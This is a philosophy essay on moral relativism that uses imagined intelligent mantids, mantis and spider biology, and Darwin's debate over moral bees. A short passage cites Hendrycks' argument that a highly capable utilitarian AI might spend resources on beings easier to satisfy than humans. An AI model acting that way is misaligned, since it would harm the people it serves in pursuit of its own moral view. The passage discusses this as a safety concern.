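# Moral relativism across possible minds: would alien or differently evolved reasoners share human values?

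## What does the case of the intelligent mantids ask?

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standpoint, such as a society's. It is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could know. Herodotus and the sophist Protagoras seem to have held versions of it in ancient Greece, but it became prominent only in the twentieth century, when anthropologists such as Franz Boas and Ruth Benedict documented how far human societies differ over right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) recounts that in 1947, during the United Nations debate on universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

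Members of all human societies, though, have similar bodies, spend years as helpless children and depend on one another in similar ways. Comparing these societies therefore leaves open whether reasoners with a quite different biology would share human values, and whether they would be mistaken if they did not. Darwin touched on this when he imagined bees with a conscience. A century later, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, the philosopher Ruse and the biologist Wilson (1986) thought it easy to conceive of an intelligent alien species whose members regard cannibalism, incest or parricide as highly moral. The mantids are a more detailed example.

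### The mantids and their rite

The mantids are an imagined species, descended from something like a praying mantis and as intelligent as humans. They run laboratories, argue about ethics and change their minds when an argument is good. After a pair mates, they hold a rite in front of friends and relatives in which the male lets the female eat him. Nobody drugs or restrains him, and he knows he could walk away and live for years. Males and females alike think he ought to go through with it. They consider refusal shameful, in roughly the way humans consider it shameful for a parent to leave a child in a burning house. They know their species' biology and have heard the obvious objections, but they have not changed their minds.

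Real mantises are nothing like this. Zimmer (2006) reports in *Sexual Cannibals in Gould's Shadow* that males can tell when females are hungry and take extra precautions.

By stipulation, the mantids are doing ethics, not just following an instinct and defending it in words. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes three conditions for crediting an artificial system with an ethics of its own: it can work out which principles to follow, it intends to do what those principles make right, and it revises them when it finds them inconsistent. The same test suits any non-human mind, and the mantids pass it.

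In other respects the mantids are suspiciously human. They feel shame and hold ceremonies that their relatives attend. *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the aliens of popular fiction, mocks the idea that life on a thousand separate planets would all turn out the same, and a mind that evolved elsewhere might well have nothing we would call shame. Here the likeness is deliberate, because changing one value and keeping almost everything else the same makes it easier to see what depends on that value. But because the case stipulates the result of the mantids' evolution, it cannot serve as evidence about what evolution produces.

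The description so far leaves out why the mantids value the rite, and the reason matters a good deal. In the *provisioning version*, they value it because it feeds their offspring. The female turns the meal into eggs, the young of a well-fed mother do better, and mantids who defend the rite cite this benefit to the young. Suppose mantid chemists invent a paste that nourishes her just as well. The males stop dying, and nearly everyone is relieved. The mantids' ultimate value, the thing they valued for itself, was the welfare of their children, and the rite was a means to it.

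In the *for-its-own-sake version*, the chemists invent the same paste, and the mantids put it in the larder but still hold the rite on the usual day. They treat the male's giving of himself as an ultimate value. They think it is a fine act, and one he owes, whatever comes of it, so they would keep the rite even if it fed no one.

Natural selection could have led to both versions in the same way. Perhaps the rite spread among the mantids' ancestors because it fed the young. That would explain how the mantids came to care about it, but a mantid in the version where they value the rite for its own sake can know this explanation without counting it among her reasons. Real communities would presumably keep up such a practice from a mix of both motives, which is why the paste is useful.

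### Four questions about them

People who hear about the mantids tend to ask several things at once. At least four need separating:

1. Would minds with a different evolutionary history have different values?
2. Does moral truth itself vary with the species?
3. Does a being have reason to act on a value that it does not hold?
4. Would its values be safe for humans?

Answering the question about different histories means making a prediction, using evidence from biology and psychology. The question about moral truth belongs to metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates the two senses of "morality" involved. In the empirical sense, the word refers to the judgments and feelings that creatures actually have, which scientists can try to explain, while in the normative sense it refers to how one ought to live. A complete account of how the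 mantids came to admire the rite would explain their morality in the empirical sense, but it would not help a male decide whether he ought to go through with it.

It is easy to confuse the question of which moral principles bind the mantids with the question of which they would come to believe. On AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, someone asked whether all intelligent species would tend towards human moral precepts. Greenberg (2011) replied that it depends on what ethics is about. If ethics consists of universal principles of practical reason, as Kant held, it applies to every rational being, including angels and devils. If it concerns how agents get along with one another, differences in biology might well lead to different ethical concerns. This reply helps explain what might bind the mantids, but not what they would come to believe, since a principle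 can apply to every rational being even if many of them have never accepted it.

### What the main positions imply about the rite

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone's attitudes are, or would be after reflection. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, likens moral truths on this view to those of science, mathematics or logic. For a realist who thinks such a truth applies to the rite, neither the mantids' sincerity nor human disgust settles whether the male ought to give himself. Realism alone doesn't settle it either. Ruse and Wilson, who reject realism, point out that if there are external moral truths, "perhaps cannibalism is obligatory". A realist may even think the same act is right for mantids and wrong for humans, if a single principle, such as a duty to provide for one's young, requires different things of creatures with different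 bodies.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standpoint, which species relativists take to be that of a species. "The male ought to give himself" can then be true relative to mantids and false relative to humans, with no further fact about which of them is right. Relativists differ over whose standpoint counts. An appraiser relativist goes by the standards of whoever makes the judgment, so a human who condemns the rite and a mantid who praises it can both be correct. An agent relativist goes by the standards of those being judged, here the mantids, so the human who condemns the rite is wrong.

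An error theorist holds that moral claims aim at objective truth and that none of them is true. On this view, the mantids are mistaken in thinking that the male owes the gift, and so are humans who think he does wrong by giving it. Error theory doesn't deny ordinary facts about the rite, such as whether the meal feeds the young, or that the neighbours will shun a male who refuses. Ruse and Wilson don't fit neatly into either error theory or species relativism. They write that people's genes deceive them into believing in a disinterested, objective morality, which is close to error theory, but also that the inherited rules behind moral thinking are relative to the species.

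A constructivist holds that moral truths depend on what follows from a valuing agent's own standpoint. The philosopher Sharon Street's formula, which Schwartz and Velasco quote and criticise, is that a normative claim is true if it is "entailed from within the practical point of view". The implications for the rite depend on whether there is anything every valuer must value, and the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) describes how constructivists split over that. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think that anyone who values anything has to value humanity, which here means rational agency and so includes mantids. Kantians would then have to work out whether a male who offers himself honours that value or betrays it. Humean constructivists think no value is compulsory, so for them the male has reason to go through with the rite if his own values, thought through, support it.

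The Humean answer differs from species relativism in how it treats dissenters, though the two can look alike. If a male has thought everything through and cares nothing for the rite, a species relativist can still tell him that, by the standards of his species, he ought to offer himself. A Humean constructivist can tell him that he ought to do so only if it follows from something else he values.

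### Why one answer does not settle the rest

A realist thinks there is a truth about the rite, but she can still expect mantids and humans to disagree about it forever, because evolution may have left the mantids unable to see it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism, philosophers generally agree that even deep and widespread moral disagreement would not directly show that moral truth is relative. A relativist who argues from disagreement needs another premise, usually that no rational method could resolve the disagreement.

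The mantids do pose a problem for a more ambitious realist. That entry's definition of moral objectivism includes the claim that people can sometimes justify true moral judgments by evidence available to any reasonable and well-informed person. The mantids are reasonable and well informed, so if they are wrong about the rite and no evidence could change their minds, there is a moral truth that such evidence cannot establish. A realist can accept one such truth, but if she has to accept a great many, she will end up with moral truths that nobody is in a position to know.

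Relativists can predict agreement too. Ruse and Wilson expect human cultures to converge in their morality because humans share much the same "epigenetic rules", their term for inherited biases in how a mind develops. Their main moral example is the avoidance of incest between brother and sister. Children who grow up close together before the age of about six do not form strong sexual bonds later, even when they are unrelated, as with children from different families in Israeli kibbutzim. A relativist with more faith in convergence could extend the prediction to every social species in the universe. Kelly Smith, a philosopher who writes about life beyond Earth, comes close to this in *Manifest Complexity*, suggesting that a moral valuation shared by all beings capable of reflecting on such things would have "a curious kind of objectivity". "Curious" seems right, because such agreement might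 still depend on how minds happened to turn out, whereas a realist's moral truths would have held even if minds had turned out otherwise.

Even people who agree that morality evolved disagree about the prediction. Ruse and Wilson infer from evolution that ethical premises probably differ from one intelligent species to another. The historian of science Robert Richards accepts that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, much as Darwin proposed, but in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* (2019) he argues against them that a radically different alien morality is impossible. If he is right, the mantids of the for-its-own-sake version may be biologically impossible, but they would still be a fair test of what moral truth depends on.

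Ruse and Wilson move quickly from the prediction to metaethics. They argue that species are likely to differ, and conclude that "no abstract moral principles exist outside the particular nature of individual species". The difference between species cannot establish that on its own. They also argue separately that external moral truths are redundant, because people would go on thinking about right and wrong just as they do even if there were no such truths. But that argument is about what explains human moral belief, and it would be equally strong if every alien agreed with humans about everything.

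The prediction is still relevant to metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism concedes that the position would probably have few supporters if people generally stopped believing in deep moral disagreement. Metaethics also bears on the prediction. The encyclopedia's entry on evolution points out that if there are moral truths that intelligent creatures can grasp, grasping them may be part of why people hold the moral beliefs they do. A realist who thinks so has some reason to expect mantids and humans to move towards the same beliefs.

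Even if realism is true and the rite is wrong, it remains an open question whether a male has any reason to avoid it. Suppose that a human visitor tells a male on the eve of his mating that he ought to leave. The relativist Gilbert Harman, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thought that judging that somebody ought to do something implies that the person has motivating reasons to do it, and that people are likely to have such reasons only where they have implicitly entered into an agreement with others. The male has an agreement with other mantids but none with the visitor, so on Harman's view her "ought" does not apply to him, however appalled she is. Many philosophers reply that a moral judgment can apply to someone whom it does not motivate. A realist could say that the wrongness of the rite gives the male a reason to leave even if no argument could make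 him feel it, or that the rite is wrong but, given what he cares about, he has no reason to leave.

### Shared values and safe ones

Suppose the mantids arrive on Earth in large numbers, with better technology than humans have. In the version where they value the rite for its own sake, they hold at least one ultimate value that most humans would find repellent. If they think the rite binds only mantid males, humans can still trade with them and decline any invitations. But if they think every male of every species owes the same gift, and that it would be cruel to let him miss it, humans are in serious trouble, even though the mantids admire the rite no more than before. The danger depends on how widely the mantids apply the value and on what they are prepared to do to those who refuse.

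*Human-compatible values* are values that a powerful mind could act on while leaving humans able to live well. They need not be the same as human values. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes the two less sharply. It treats basic values as typical of a species, with survival and reproduction as the most basic, and warns that an AI agent "might have different values, thus risking conflict". Similar values can bring conflict too, and the same paper allows that the values of different species compete. Two species that each put their own survival and their own children first have, in one sense, the same values, and those values set them against each other when food runs short.

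Correct values, if there are any, would not guarantee human safety either. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues this about machines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He thinks people need several premises before they can count on a highly intelligent agent to be moral, including that true moral claims are good for humans when AIs apply them. He observes that the existing best guesses at morality are "often not human-compatible". If happiness is all that counts, for example, a utilitarian machine might do better to spend its resources on beings that are easier to make happy than humans. The mantids raise the same worry. If males everywhere really did owe the gift, the mantids would be right to collect it from humans, and that would not make humans any safer.

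## Would evolution make a species value self-sacrifice?

Most male praying mantises try to avoid being eaten by their mates. In 2006 the biologists Jonathan Lelito and William Brown tested this by varying how hungry a female was and which way she faced. A hungry female is more likely to eat a male, and she can strike him more easily if he approaches head-on. According to Live Science's *Praying Mantids Wise to Sexual Cannibalism Risk*, males responded to greater danger by approaching more slowly, courting more and mounting from farther away. Brown said that males are "clearly not complicit" in being eaten.

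Prete and Wolfe, in *Religious supplicant, seductive cannibal, or reflex machine?*, think mantises are opportunistic predators that sometimes eat one another, and that mating has little to do with it. But when they showed 149 psychology students a picture of a mantis and asked for one thing they knew about it, the most common answer, from 57 of them, was that the female eats her mate. How often females do this varies a great deal between species. Brown, Muntz and Ladowski (2012), in *Low Mate Encounter Rate Increases Male Risk Taking in a Sexually Cannibalistic Praying Mantis*, estimate that it happens in at most about 46% of mating attempts in one Australian species, while in others it doesn't happen at all.

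University of Hamburg's *Praying Mantises* (2025) describes an experiment on the species *Miomantis caffra*, in which Laura Knapwerth and Nathan Burke fed some females two flies a week and others eight. They then put males in a T-shaped tunnel to choose between an underfed female and a better-fed one by scent alone. The males chose the underfed female in 68% of cases. Underfed females attacked males three times as often as better-fed females did and ate them four times as often, and females that ate a male produced clutches that were 52% heavier. The researchers think hungry females give off a dishonest scent, which would mean that the males they eat die because they were misled.

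### What a male can gain by dying

In 1984 some biologists suggested that a male might benefit if his mate ate him, because his body would help feed his own young. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked the idea, arguing that sexual cannibalism was a rare by-product of hungry females lunging at whatever came near. When Zimmer reviewed the debate in 2006, the feeding hypothesis still had no support.

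There is now some evidence that a male mantis contributes more to his offspring when the female eats him. In *Sexual cannibalism increases male material investment in offspring*, Brown and Barry (2016) fed Chinese mantises crickets with radioactive labels to trace material from the male's body into the eggs. They let half of the females eat their mates and stopped the other half. Males that survived passed on about 25% of their labelled material, in the ejaculate, while males that were eaten passed on about 89%, according to Live Science's *Friends with Benefits?*. Females that ate their mates produced nearly 51 more eggs on average, according to Macquarie University's *Pray you don’t get eaten* (2016). The difference didn't appear in the first batch of eggs. Later egg sacs held about twice as many eggs, but the results varied so widely that the size of the effect is uncertain.

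Another meal is not always as good for the female's reproduction as her mate. *Sexual cannibalism and population viability* cites work on dark fishing spiders in which females that ate their mates had twice as many offspring as females that got a different meal. So the provisioning version of the mantids' rite has a rough counterpart in nature, though no one has shown that the males are willing.

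Male Australian redback spiders behave as if they were willing to be eaten. Andrade (1996) reports in *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* that the male places himself above the female's jaws while they mate. A male that is eaten mates for longer and fertilises more eggs than one that survives, and the female is more likely to reject the next male.

Neither advantage involves feeding the young. A redback male dies to fertilize a larger share of the eggs than his rivals. If the mantids' rite had evolved for that reason, a mantid who defended it by saying it fed the children would be wrong about the facts.

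### When selection favours the gift

Suppose that a mating produces n offspring if the male survives it, and n(1 + g) if the female eats him afterwards, so that g is the proportional gain from his death. A survivor mates once more with probability p and has another n offspring if he does. On average, then, he leaves n + pn, or n(1 + p). Selection favours the gift when

n(1 + g) > n(1 + p), which is to say, when g > p.

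If g = 0.2 and p = 0.1, a male who sacrifices himself leaves 1.2n offspring and one who escapes leaves 1.1n, so selection favors self-sacrifice. If p is 0.5 instead, a male who escapes leaves 1.5n, so selection favors escape.

This simplification assumes that the male fathers all the offspring in question, whether he lives or dies. It also assumes that he dies only after passing on his sperm, since a male killed while courting has zero fitness, as Foellmer and Fairbairn (2004) point out. Finally, it assumes that a survivor mates at most once more, producing as many offspring as the first time, and does nothing for his young. The assumption that fathers give no care fits mantises but may not fit mantids. If mantid children need years of teaching, as human children do, a father's death harms them and reduces g.

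The assumption about paternity matters most. If a male fathers a share e of the offspring when the female eats him, and a share s of each brood when he survives, the condition becomes e(1 + g) > s(1 + p). Being eaten can then leave him more offspring even if his body adds no eggs. Suppose, as an invented example, that dying raises his share from 40% to 80%. With g at zero, he leaves 0.8n offspring by dying and 0.4n(1 + p) by living, so dying leaves him more whenever p is below 1.

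Redbacks seem to be in roughly this position, and their p is low as well. In *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*, Andrade (2003) found that more than 80% of males die without finding a potential mate. If a second search is as dangerous as the first, a survivor's chance of mating again is below 0.2. Females eat their mates in 65% of matings, and Andrade calculates that evolution would favor self-sacrifice even if males stayed fertile all their lives. By contrast, the field data and model in *Males mate with multiple females to increase offspring numbers in a nursery web spider* suggest that males of that species have the chance to mate several times, so they probably do better to avoid being eaten.

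Nobody can yet calculate whether a male Chinese mantis leaves more offspring by being eaten. The extra eggs come in later clutches, and if the female mates again before laying them, another male may father some of the young that the dead male's body fed, so he could gain much less than she does. Live Science noted in 2016 that researchers had not yet studied the male's likely share of the eggs or his chance of mating again. The caution that Lelito and Brown observed doesn't settle the question, because some females strike before mating, and a male has good reason to avoid that even if being eaten afterwards would leave him more offspring.

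Some evidence does suggest, though, that p affects how males behave. Brown and colleagues kept some males away from females for five days and gave others a new female every day. The males with daily access were careful around hungry females that faced them, while the isolated males approached quickly and came close whatever the danger. In a second experiment, hungry females ate more than 20% of the males with regular access and nearly 80% of the isolated ones, although the cages may have made escape harder. This is the direction the inequality predicts, since a male with few prospects has less to lose. But the isolated males may only have been keener to mate, and accepting more risk in order to mate is different from offering oneself to be eaten.

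### Dying for relatives

Selection can also favour self-sacrifice in animals that never breed. Under Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton set out in 1964, a gene for helping can spread when rb > c. Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene through common descent. For full siblings, r is one half.

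Suppose that n is 100 and p is 0.1, so a male who dies after mating gives up 10 expected offspring. If he fed himself to his sister, she would have to produce more than 20 extra young to make up for the loss. If he fed himself to his mate, she would have to produce more than 10, because those young would be his own.

Sterile workers among ants, bees, wasps and termites are the famous example of evolved self-sacrifice. On average, a worker is as closely related to her full siblings as she would be to her own children. If her help adds more siblings to the colony than the number of children she could have raised alone, selection can favour her staying to work, and even dying to defend the nest.

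Mantises have little or no access to this route, because the young scatter after hatching and an adult would rarely be near enough to a sister to help her. If the mantids' rite has a biological origin, it more likely lies in how the father's death benefits his own offspring.

### From a behaviour to a value

None of these animals values anything in the sense that matters here. A spider can inherit a tendency to put himself in the female's jaws without having any view about whether spiders should do so. When a reader asked University of Toronto Magazine how natural selection could produce the redback's "dance of death", Andrade replied that the word "deliberately" was shorthand and was "not meant to imply cognition".

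To value self-sacrifice, a mantid male has to be able to think about the act beforehand and see that he could do something else. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, traces human moral agency to this kind of self-reflection, the ability to observe one's own thoughts and actions and consider their possible consequences. Evolution might supply the raw material, a basic feeling that some acts are called for, as Sharon Street supposes it did for humans. But a male who felt drawn to the rite and never thought further would have only an urge.

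Language lets mantids discuss an act that nobody is performing. They can tell their sons about males who sacrificed themselves and males who ran, and give reasons for others to dispute. Through praise and blame, they turn one male's inclination into a standard for everyone, including males who don't feel that inclination.

Praise and blame can also change what selection favours, so a norm could help preserve the tendency that gave rise to it. Suppose a male who walks away normally has a p of 0.5, and g is 0.2. Selection then doesn't favour the gift. But if females refuse any male they know to have run from an earlier mate, his p might drop to 0.1, and selection would favour the gift even though his body feeds the young no better than before.

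Females benefit from such a norm because they get the meal even when the male would have done better to leave. In *Miomantis caffra*, hungry females attract males with a misleading scent. Praise might mislead male mantids in the same way, and a thoughtful male might well suspect this. By stipulation, however, the mantids have considered this possibility, and the males still approve of the norm.

The inequality fits the present-day mantids poorly. A male who leaves can expect to live for years, so unless the others shun him, his p is presumably high. Once the chemists' paste feeds the female as well as he would, g falls to zero and the gift never gives him a reproductive advantage. In the version where mantids value the sacrifice for its own sake, selection therefore now works against any inherited inclination to take part. The rite could still last a long time, because selection is slow and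 mantids can teach the value to children who don't inherit the inclination. Monks and nuns have no children, but monasteries have lasted for centuries by recruiting from other families.

### Could a solitary hunter become a moral species?

Kracher thinks imagined aliens bear on human conduct only if they could exist in our universe, or very nearly. Their evolution and culture have to make sense. He borrows a parable from the architect Adolf Loos, in which a professor shows a saddler a highly imaginative saddle design. The saddler answers that he would have that much imagination too if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather.

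Kracher doubts that evolution could produce the Malacandrans, the unfallen aliens in C. S. Lewis's novels. They never have more young than their planet can feed, and they don't mind this limit. But natural selection works only where creatures produce more offspring than are needed to replace them, so an evolved species would have inherited a tendency to want more offspring, and reason would be unlikely to remove that tendency all at once.

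The problem with the mantid example is that the mantids' ancestors hunted alone. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, expects problem-solving to be common wherever there is life, since even insects learn, use tools and recognise individuals. Human-like intelligence is much rarer, having appeared on Earth in perhaps one species out of ten million. She describes it as a combination of flexible, abstract thought with life in large, highly cooperative societies. That combination made possible language and a culture in which each generation builds on the last. Some solitary animals are fairly intelligent, but a clever mantis that hardly ever met another adult would have little occasion to praise or blame anyone.

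This doesn't rule out a solitary hunter's descendants becoming intelligent and cooperative. Dornhaus says that biologists don't know why humans became so intelligent, and that group size is a poor guide to a species' intelligence. She finds sexual selection the most plausible explanation, in which large brains evolve because they impress mates, as a peacock's tail does. Solitary animals court each other too, so the mantids' ancestors could have evolved large brains this way. They would still have needed to start living together and cooperating, whether through kinship, reciprocity or something else.

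Living together would also weaken the evolutionary reason for the rite. Self-sacrifice benefits male redbacks partly because females are scattered and males usually die looking for another. In a village, a male could easily find another mate. The conditions that favor self-sacrifice are therefore close to the opposite of those in which a species could come to talk about it.

We can still construct a history that works. The gift evolves while the mantids' ancestors are solitary and p is very low. Later, females begin to nest side by side to guard their eggs, the young stay with their mothers, and over a very long time the species learns to speak. A male could now find a second mate easily, but by then females shun males who run. Gould would have rejected this story because its only merit is that it is consistent. It may be enough for the mantids to pass Kracher's test, though I wouldn't call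 such mantids likely, and neither would Dornhaus.

If no such history were possible, nobody would need to prepare for meeting the mantids, and people's reactions to the case would deserve less trust because they would have only half imagined the creature's life. Kracher quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's complaint that her colleagues claim to imagine a strange tribe "without going to the trouble of actually doing it".

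The mantids could still test a principle. The claim that every rational being has a duty to preserve its own life applies to mantids too, even though real mantises don't form villages. A species relativist likewise has to say what would be true for any species with a standpoint of its own. Kracher considers impossible aliens mostly useless for moral arguments, but he uses Lewis's aliens to criticise the view that evil came into the world from outside, and whether that view is true depends partly on what evolution can produce. Whether a male mantid's duty depends on the values of his species doesn't depend on biology in that way.

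The test would fail if the description of the mantids were incoherent, that is, if nobody could be informed and reflective and still believe that he owed his life in this way. Human examples suggest that it is coherent. Parents have knowingly died for their children, and few people think them irrational. People traditionally even admired something like self-sacrifice for its own sake, in captains who went down with their ships after the last lifeboat had gone, when staying aboard saved nobody.

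## What did Darwin and his critics make of bees with a conscience?

A moral bee is easier to imagine than a moral mantis, because bees already live together. Charles Darwin used bees in *The Descent of Man* (1871) to make a point about conscience, and relativists, sceptics and believers in moral progress have all drawn on the example since.

### Darwin's hive

Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as a human's. He described the process in four steps. First, social instincts make an animal enjoy its fellows' company, sympathise with them and help them, though only within its own group. Second, as its mind develops, it remembers what it did and why. Hunger can be overwhelming but is hard to recall vividly afterwards, while the social instinct is always present, so an animal that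 gave way to hunger at the group's expense feels dissatisfied when it looks back. Third, language allows the group to express its wishes, and public opinion becomes a guide to conduct. Fourth, habit strengthens all of this.

In a letter of March 1871, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, Darwin gave the example of a pointer, a hunting dog that is supposed to stand still when it finds game. He thought a good pointer that gave in to temptation and rushed at a hare would feel dissatisfied with itself afterwards.

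This process doesn't determine what the animal will feel bad about. Darwin wrote that various animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things, and that a sense of right and wrong could vary in the same way. His extreme example was that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees do kill or drive out the males, called drones, when the colony no longer needs them.

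Darwin insisted that such a bee would still have a conscience. Suppose she is tired one evening and lets a brother escape. When the tiredness passes, her instinct to serve the hive returns, and she feels that she ought to have killed him. Her conscience works as a human's does, although what she feels she ought to do is horrible. Darwin expected any clever social animal to have a conscience, but he thought its sense of right and wrong would depend on how it lived.

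Darwin's phrase "the same conditions" is vague. A human baby raised in an enormous hive would still have human instincts and might be fond of her brothers. In *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, Lillehammer notes that Darwin doesn't separate circumstances outside the individual from those inside. The example seems to need people who share bees' evolutionary history as well as their living conditions.

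### Cobbe's Martians

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher and campaigner for women's rights, reviewed Darwin's book in the year it came out. She did not object to the evolution of bodies, which she found a more religious idea than creation in six days. But she believed that a moral law binds every free agent in the universe and that humans know it through reason or conscience. In *Darwinism in Morals*, which Stone reprints in *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022), she complained that Darwin had turned the moral sense into a "provincial prejudice" and imagined "better-informed people now residing in Mars" smiling at it.

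Cobbe readily accepted that different lives bring different duties. If nobody needed food, there could be no duty to feed the hungry, and in a world of immortals there could be no murder. She compared ethics with geometry. A triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a particular field to know whether the theorem applies to it. Similarly, she thought, people know by intuition that they ought to love their neighbour, but they have to find out what the neighbour needs.

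Cobbe would not accept that the principles themselves could change. She thought the idea of benevolence could not be stretched to cover the workers' killing of the drones. Ordinary bees are guiltless because they have no moral sense, but Darwin's bee has one and stings her brother to death with a clear conscience. Cobbe likened the human moral sense to a compass needle that wavers but normally points to one true pole. If Darwin was right, she thought, there was no such pole, and God himself might have a moral code that included every cruelty.

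Cobbe also asked whether anyone had ever found a reversed conscience. Some peoples had killed infant girls or the elderly for centuries because it was useful, she argued, but nobody had seen them come to regard it as a duty. Her evidence came second-hand, from Victorian reports about people she called savages, and some of it counts against her claim. In a later essay in the same volume, she repeats Herodotus's story that the Massagetae killed and ate their aged relatives and thought this the happiest kind of death. If the story is true, they valued the custom for more than its convenience. But they seem to have thought they were doing the old a kindness, which fits her view that the underlying principle stays the same.

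Cobbe also objected that Darwin had not explained conscience. He traced remorse to goodwill, which returns once a selfish impulse has passed. She thought that people usually dislike someone more after injuring him, and that Darwin had "theorized as if the world were made of Darwins". In her example of an accident at sea, a man who kills his friend by mistake while trying to save him will feel regret, perhaps for years, but one who withholds help out of jealousy will feel remorse for the rest of his life, even if nobody could ever find out.

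If Cobbe is right that regret differs from guilt, Darwin's bee might regret not killing her brother but not feel guilty about sparing him. Darwin can appeal to public opinion as well as to returning instinct, since a bee who failed the hive would know what the others thought of her. But public opinion explains shame in front of the hive better than it explains guilt over something the other bees don't know about.

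Darwin and Cobbe had disagreed about method before. Cobbe had persuaded Darwin to read Kant, and in a letter that the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, he told her that Kant looked "exclusively into his own mind". He described himself as a "degraded wretch" who looked at the moral sense from outside, by way of apes and savages. It is hard for an outside observer to tell regret from remorse.

### A milder solution

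The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in a review of Cobbe's essays for the *Academy* in June 1872, thought she had misunderstood Darwin. As Stone summarises it, he took Darwin to mean only that which actions best serve the general happiness depends on circumstances, which does not threaten morality. He also remarked that a "superior bee" would surely "aspire to a milder solution" of the population question. A colony could, for instance, raise fewer brothers.

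Sidgwick's remark implies a belief in moral progress. In his view, a bee who became more intelligent would notice that the drones had something to lose and look for an alternative to killing them, rather than only find reasons for what her instincts already told her. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, who judged actions by the happiness they produce. He thought a reasoner could grasp that one individual's good matters no more than another's, so he had grounds for expecting an intelligent bee to grasp it too.

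The writer and politician John Morley, who also reviewed *The Descent of Man*, suggested in a letter to Darwin how such progress might happen. Communities select ideals of character through opinion, laws and institutions, he wrote, and pass them on "in the air" instead of from father to son. A hive with laws and arguments could therefore soften its rules long before its instincts changed. It could also harden them, since the bees might just as easily come to admire the most efficient killers.

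Darwin answered both critics in a note to the revised edition. He called Sidgwick's discussion able, but pointed out that many human societies had dealt with population by killing infant girls, by letting women have several husbands and by promiscuity. He therefore doubted that a superior bee would choose anything milder. This is a good reply to the view that human-level intelligence is enough to make a species gentle. Sidgwick could still say that humans were still improving, and that a superior bee might surpass them.

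Darwin replied to Cobbe that she had overlooked the fact that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. She had written that general acceptance of his theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin hoped that few people held their belief in the permanence of virtue "on so weak a tenure".

Darwin's reply doesn't quite meet Cobbe's objection. He assumed she was worried that a bee's social duty would injure individuals, and he explained what purpose the injury served. But Cobbe wanted to know whether a conscience that approved of such killing could be as trustworthy as a human one. The benefit to the hive helps explain why the bees would approve of the killing, but they might still be wrong.

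### What the good of the community would permit

Darwin's standard for judging the bees was the general good, which he defined, in a passage that Stone quotes, as whatever allows as many individuals as possible to grow up "in full vigour and health". If killing the drones lets the colony raise more healthy bees, by this standard the bees are arguably entitled to their ethics, much as humans are to theirs.

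Lillehammer shows that this creates a problem for Darwin. In answering Sidgwick, Darwin had just cited infanticide as a human solution to the population problem. If the bees' killings are right because the instinct arose for the good of the colony, then infanticide is right wherever the practice arose for the good of a human group. Darwin doesn't show that it arose in any other way, so he seems committed to approving of it, which Lillehammer doubts he would or should do.

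Suppose a small band has ten newborn children and food for eight. If all ten share it, they all grow up sickly. If the parents kill two of the girls, the other eight thrive. If the right act is the one that rears the most individuals in full vigour and health, the parents ought to kill the two girls.

Darwin could reply that infanticide seldom benefited a group. That may be true, but his objection to infanticide would then depend on the food supply, and most people who condemn it don't think their judgment depends on that. He could also say that he was only describing what bees would feel. He writes that to the bee, one course "would have been right and the other wrong", which may mean only that it would have seemed so to her. But then he has no answer to Cobbe. According to Lillehammer, Darwin needs to say when and why a change in circumstances justifies a change in moral beliefs, rather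 than merely causing one.

Another possibility is to extend moral concern to more individuals. Darwin thought that human sympathy might eventually extend to all sentient beings. A bee with sympathies that wide would care about her brothers and would presumably look for Sidgwick's milder solution.

Sidgwick thought Darwin had chosen the wrong standard. He objected that if the good consists in a creature having perfect faculties, nobody can tell higher forms of existence from lower ones, so a flourishing hive would do as well as a flourishing town. He preferred happiness as the standard, but that doesn't automatically save the girls or the drones. The superior bee could choose a milder solution only if one existed. If killing two children really were the only way for the other eight to live happily, a utilitarian would have to consider killing them seriously too.

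### If evolution produced conscience, why trust it?

Sidgwick returned to the subject in 1876 with *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice*, published in the first issue of the philosophy journal *Mind*. He now granted Darwin that the most important function of the moral sense is to enforce habits that no human society could do without. But he denied that this origin gave anyone a reason to distrust the moral sense.

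As Lillehammer sets out the argument, every moral principle people have held has come from somewhere, so having an origin cannot help to distinguish true principles from false ones. To those who might conclude that all moral principles are suspect, Sidgwick answered that every human faculty is the outcome of a long development. People learned higher mathematics, for example, long after they had begun making moral judgments. If a long development discredits a belief, it also discredits mathematics and the scientific reasoning behind the theory of evolution, leaving the sceptic with no premises. Sidgwick concluded that the theory had "little or no bearing upon ethics".

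Lillehammer calls this reply powerful but "too good to be true". The bees are troubling because people with a different history might have had a very different and abominable conscience. Arithmetic doesn't seem to vary in that way. A bee who counted twelve larvae where there were twenty would leave eight to starve. So intelligent bees and humans would probably agree about how many brothers are in the hive, even if they disagreed about whether to kill them.

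In a later paper, Sidgwick wrote that a better argument against apparently self-evident moral beliefs, based on their origin, would have to show that origins of that kind are more likely to produce false beliefs than true ones. He could not recall seeing a systematic attempt to do this. Philosophers have since made several attempts, which have drawn many replies.

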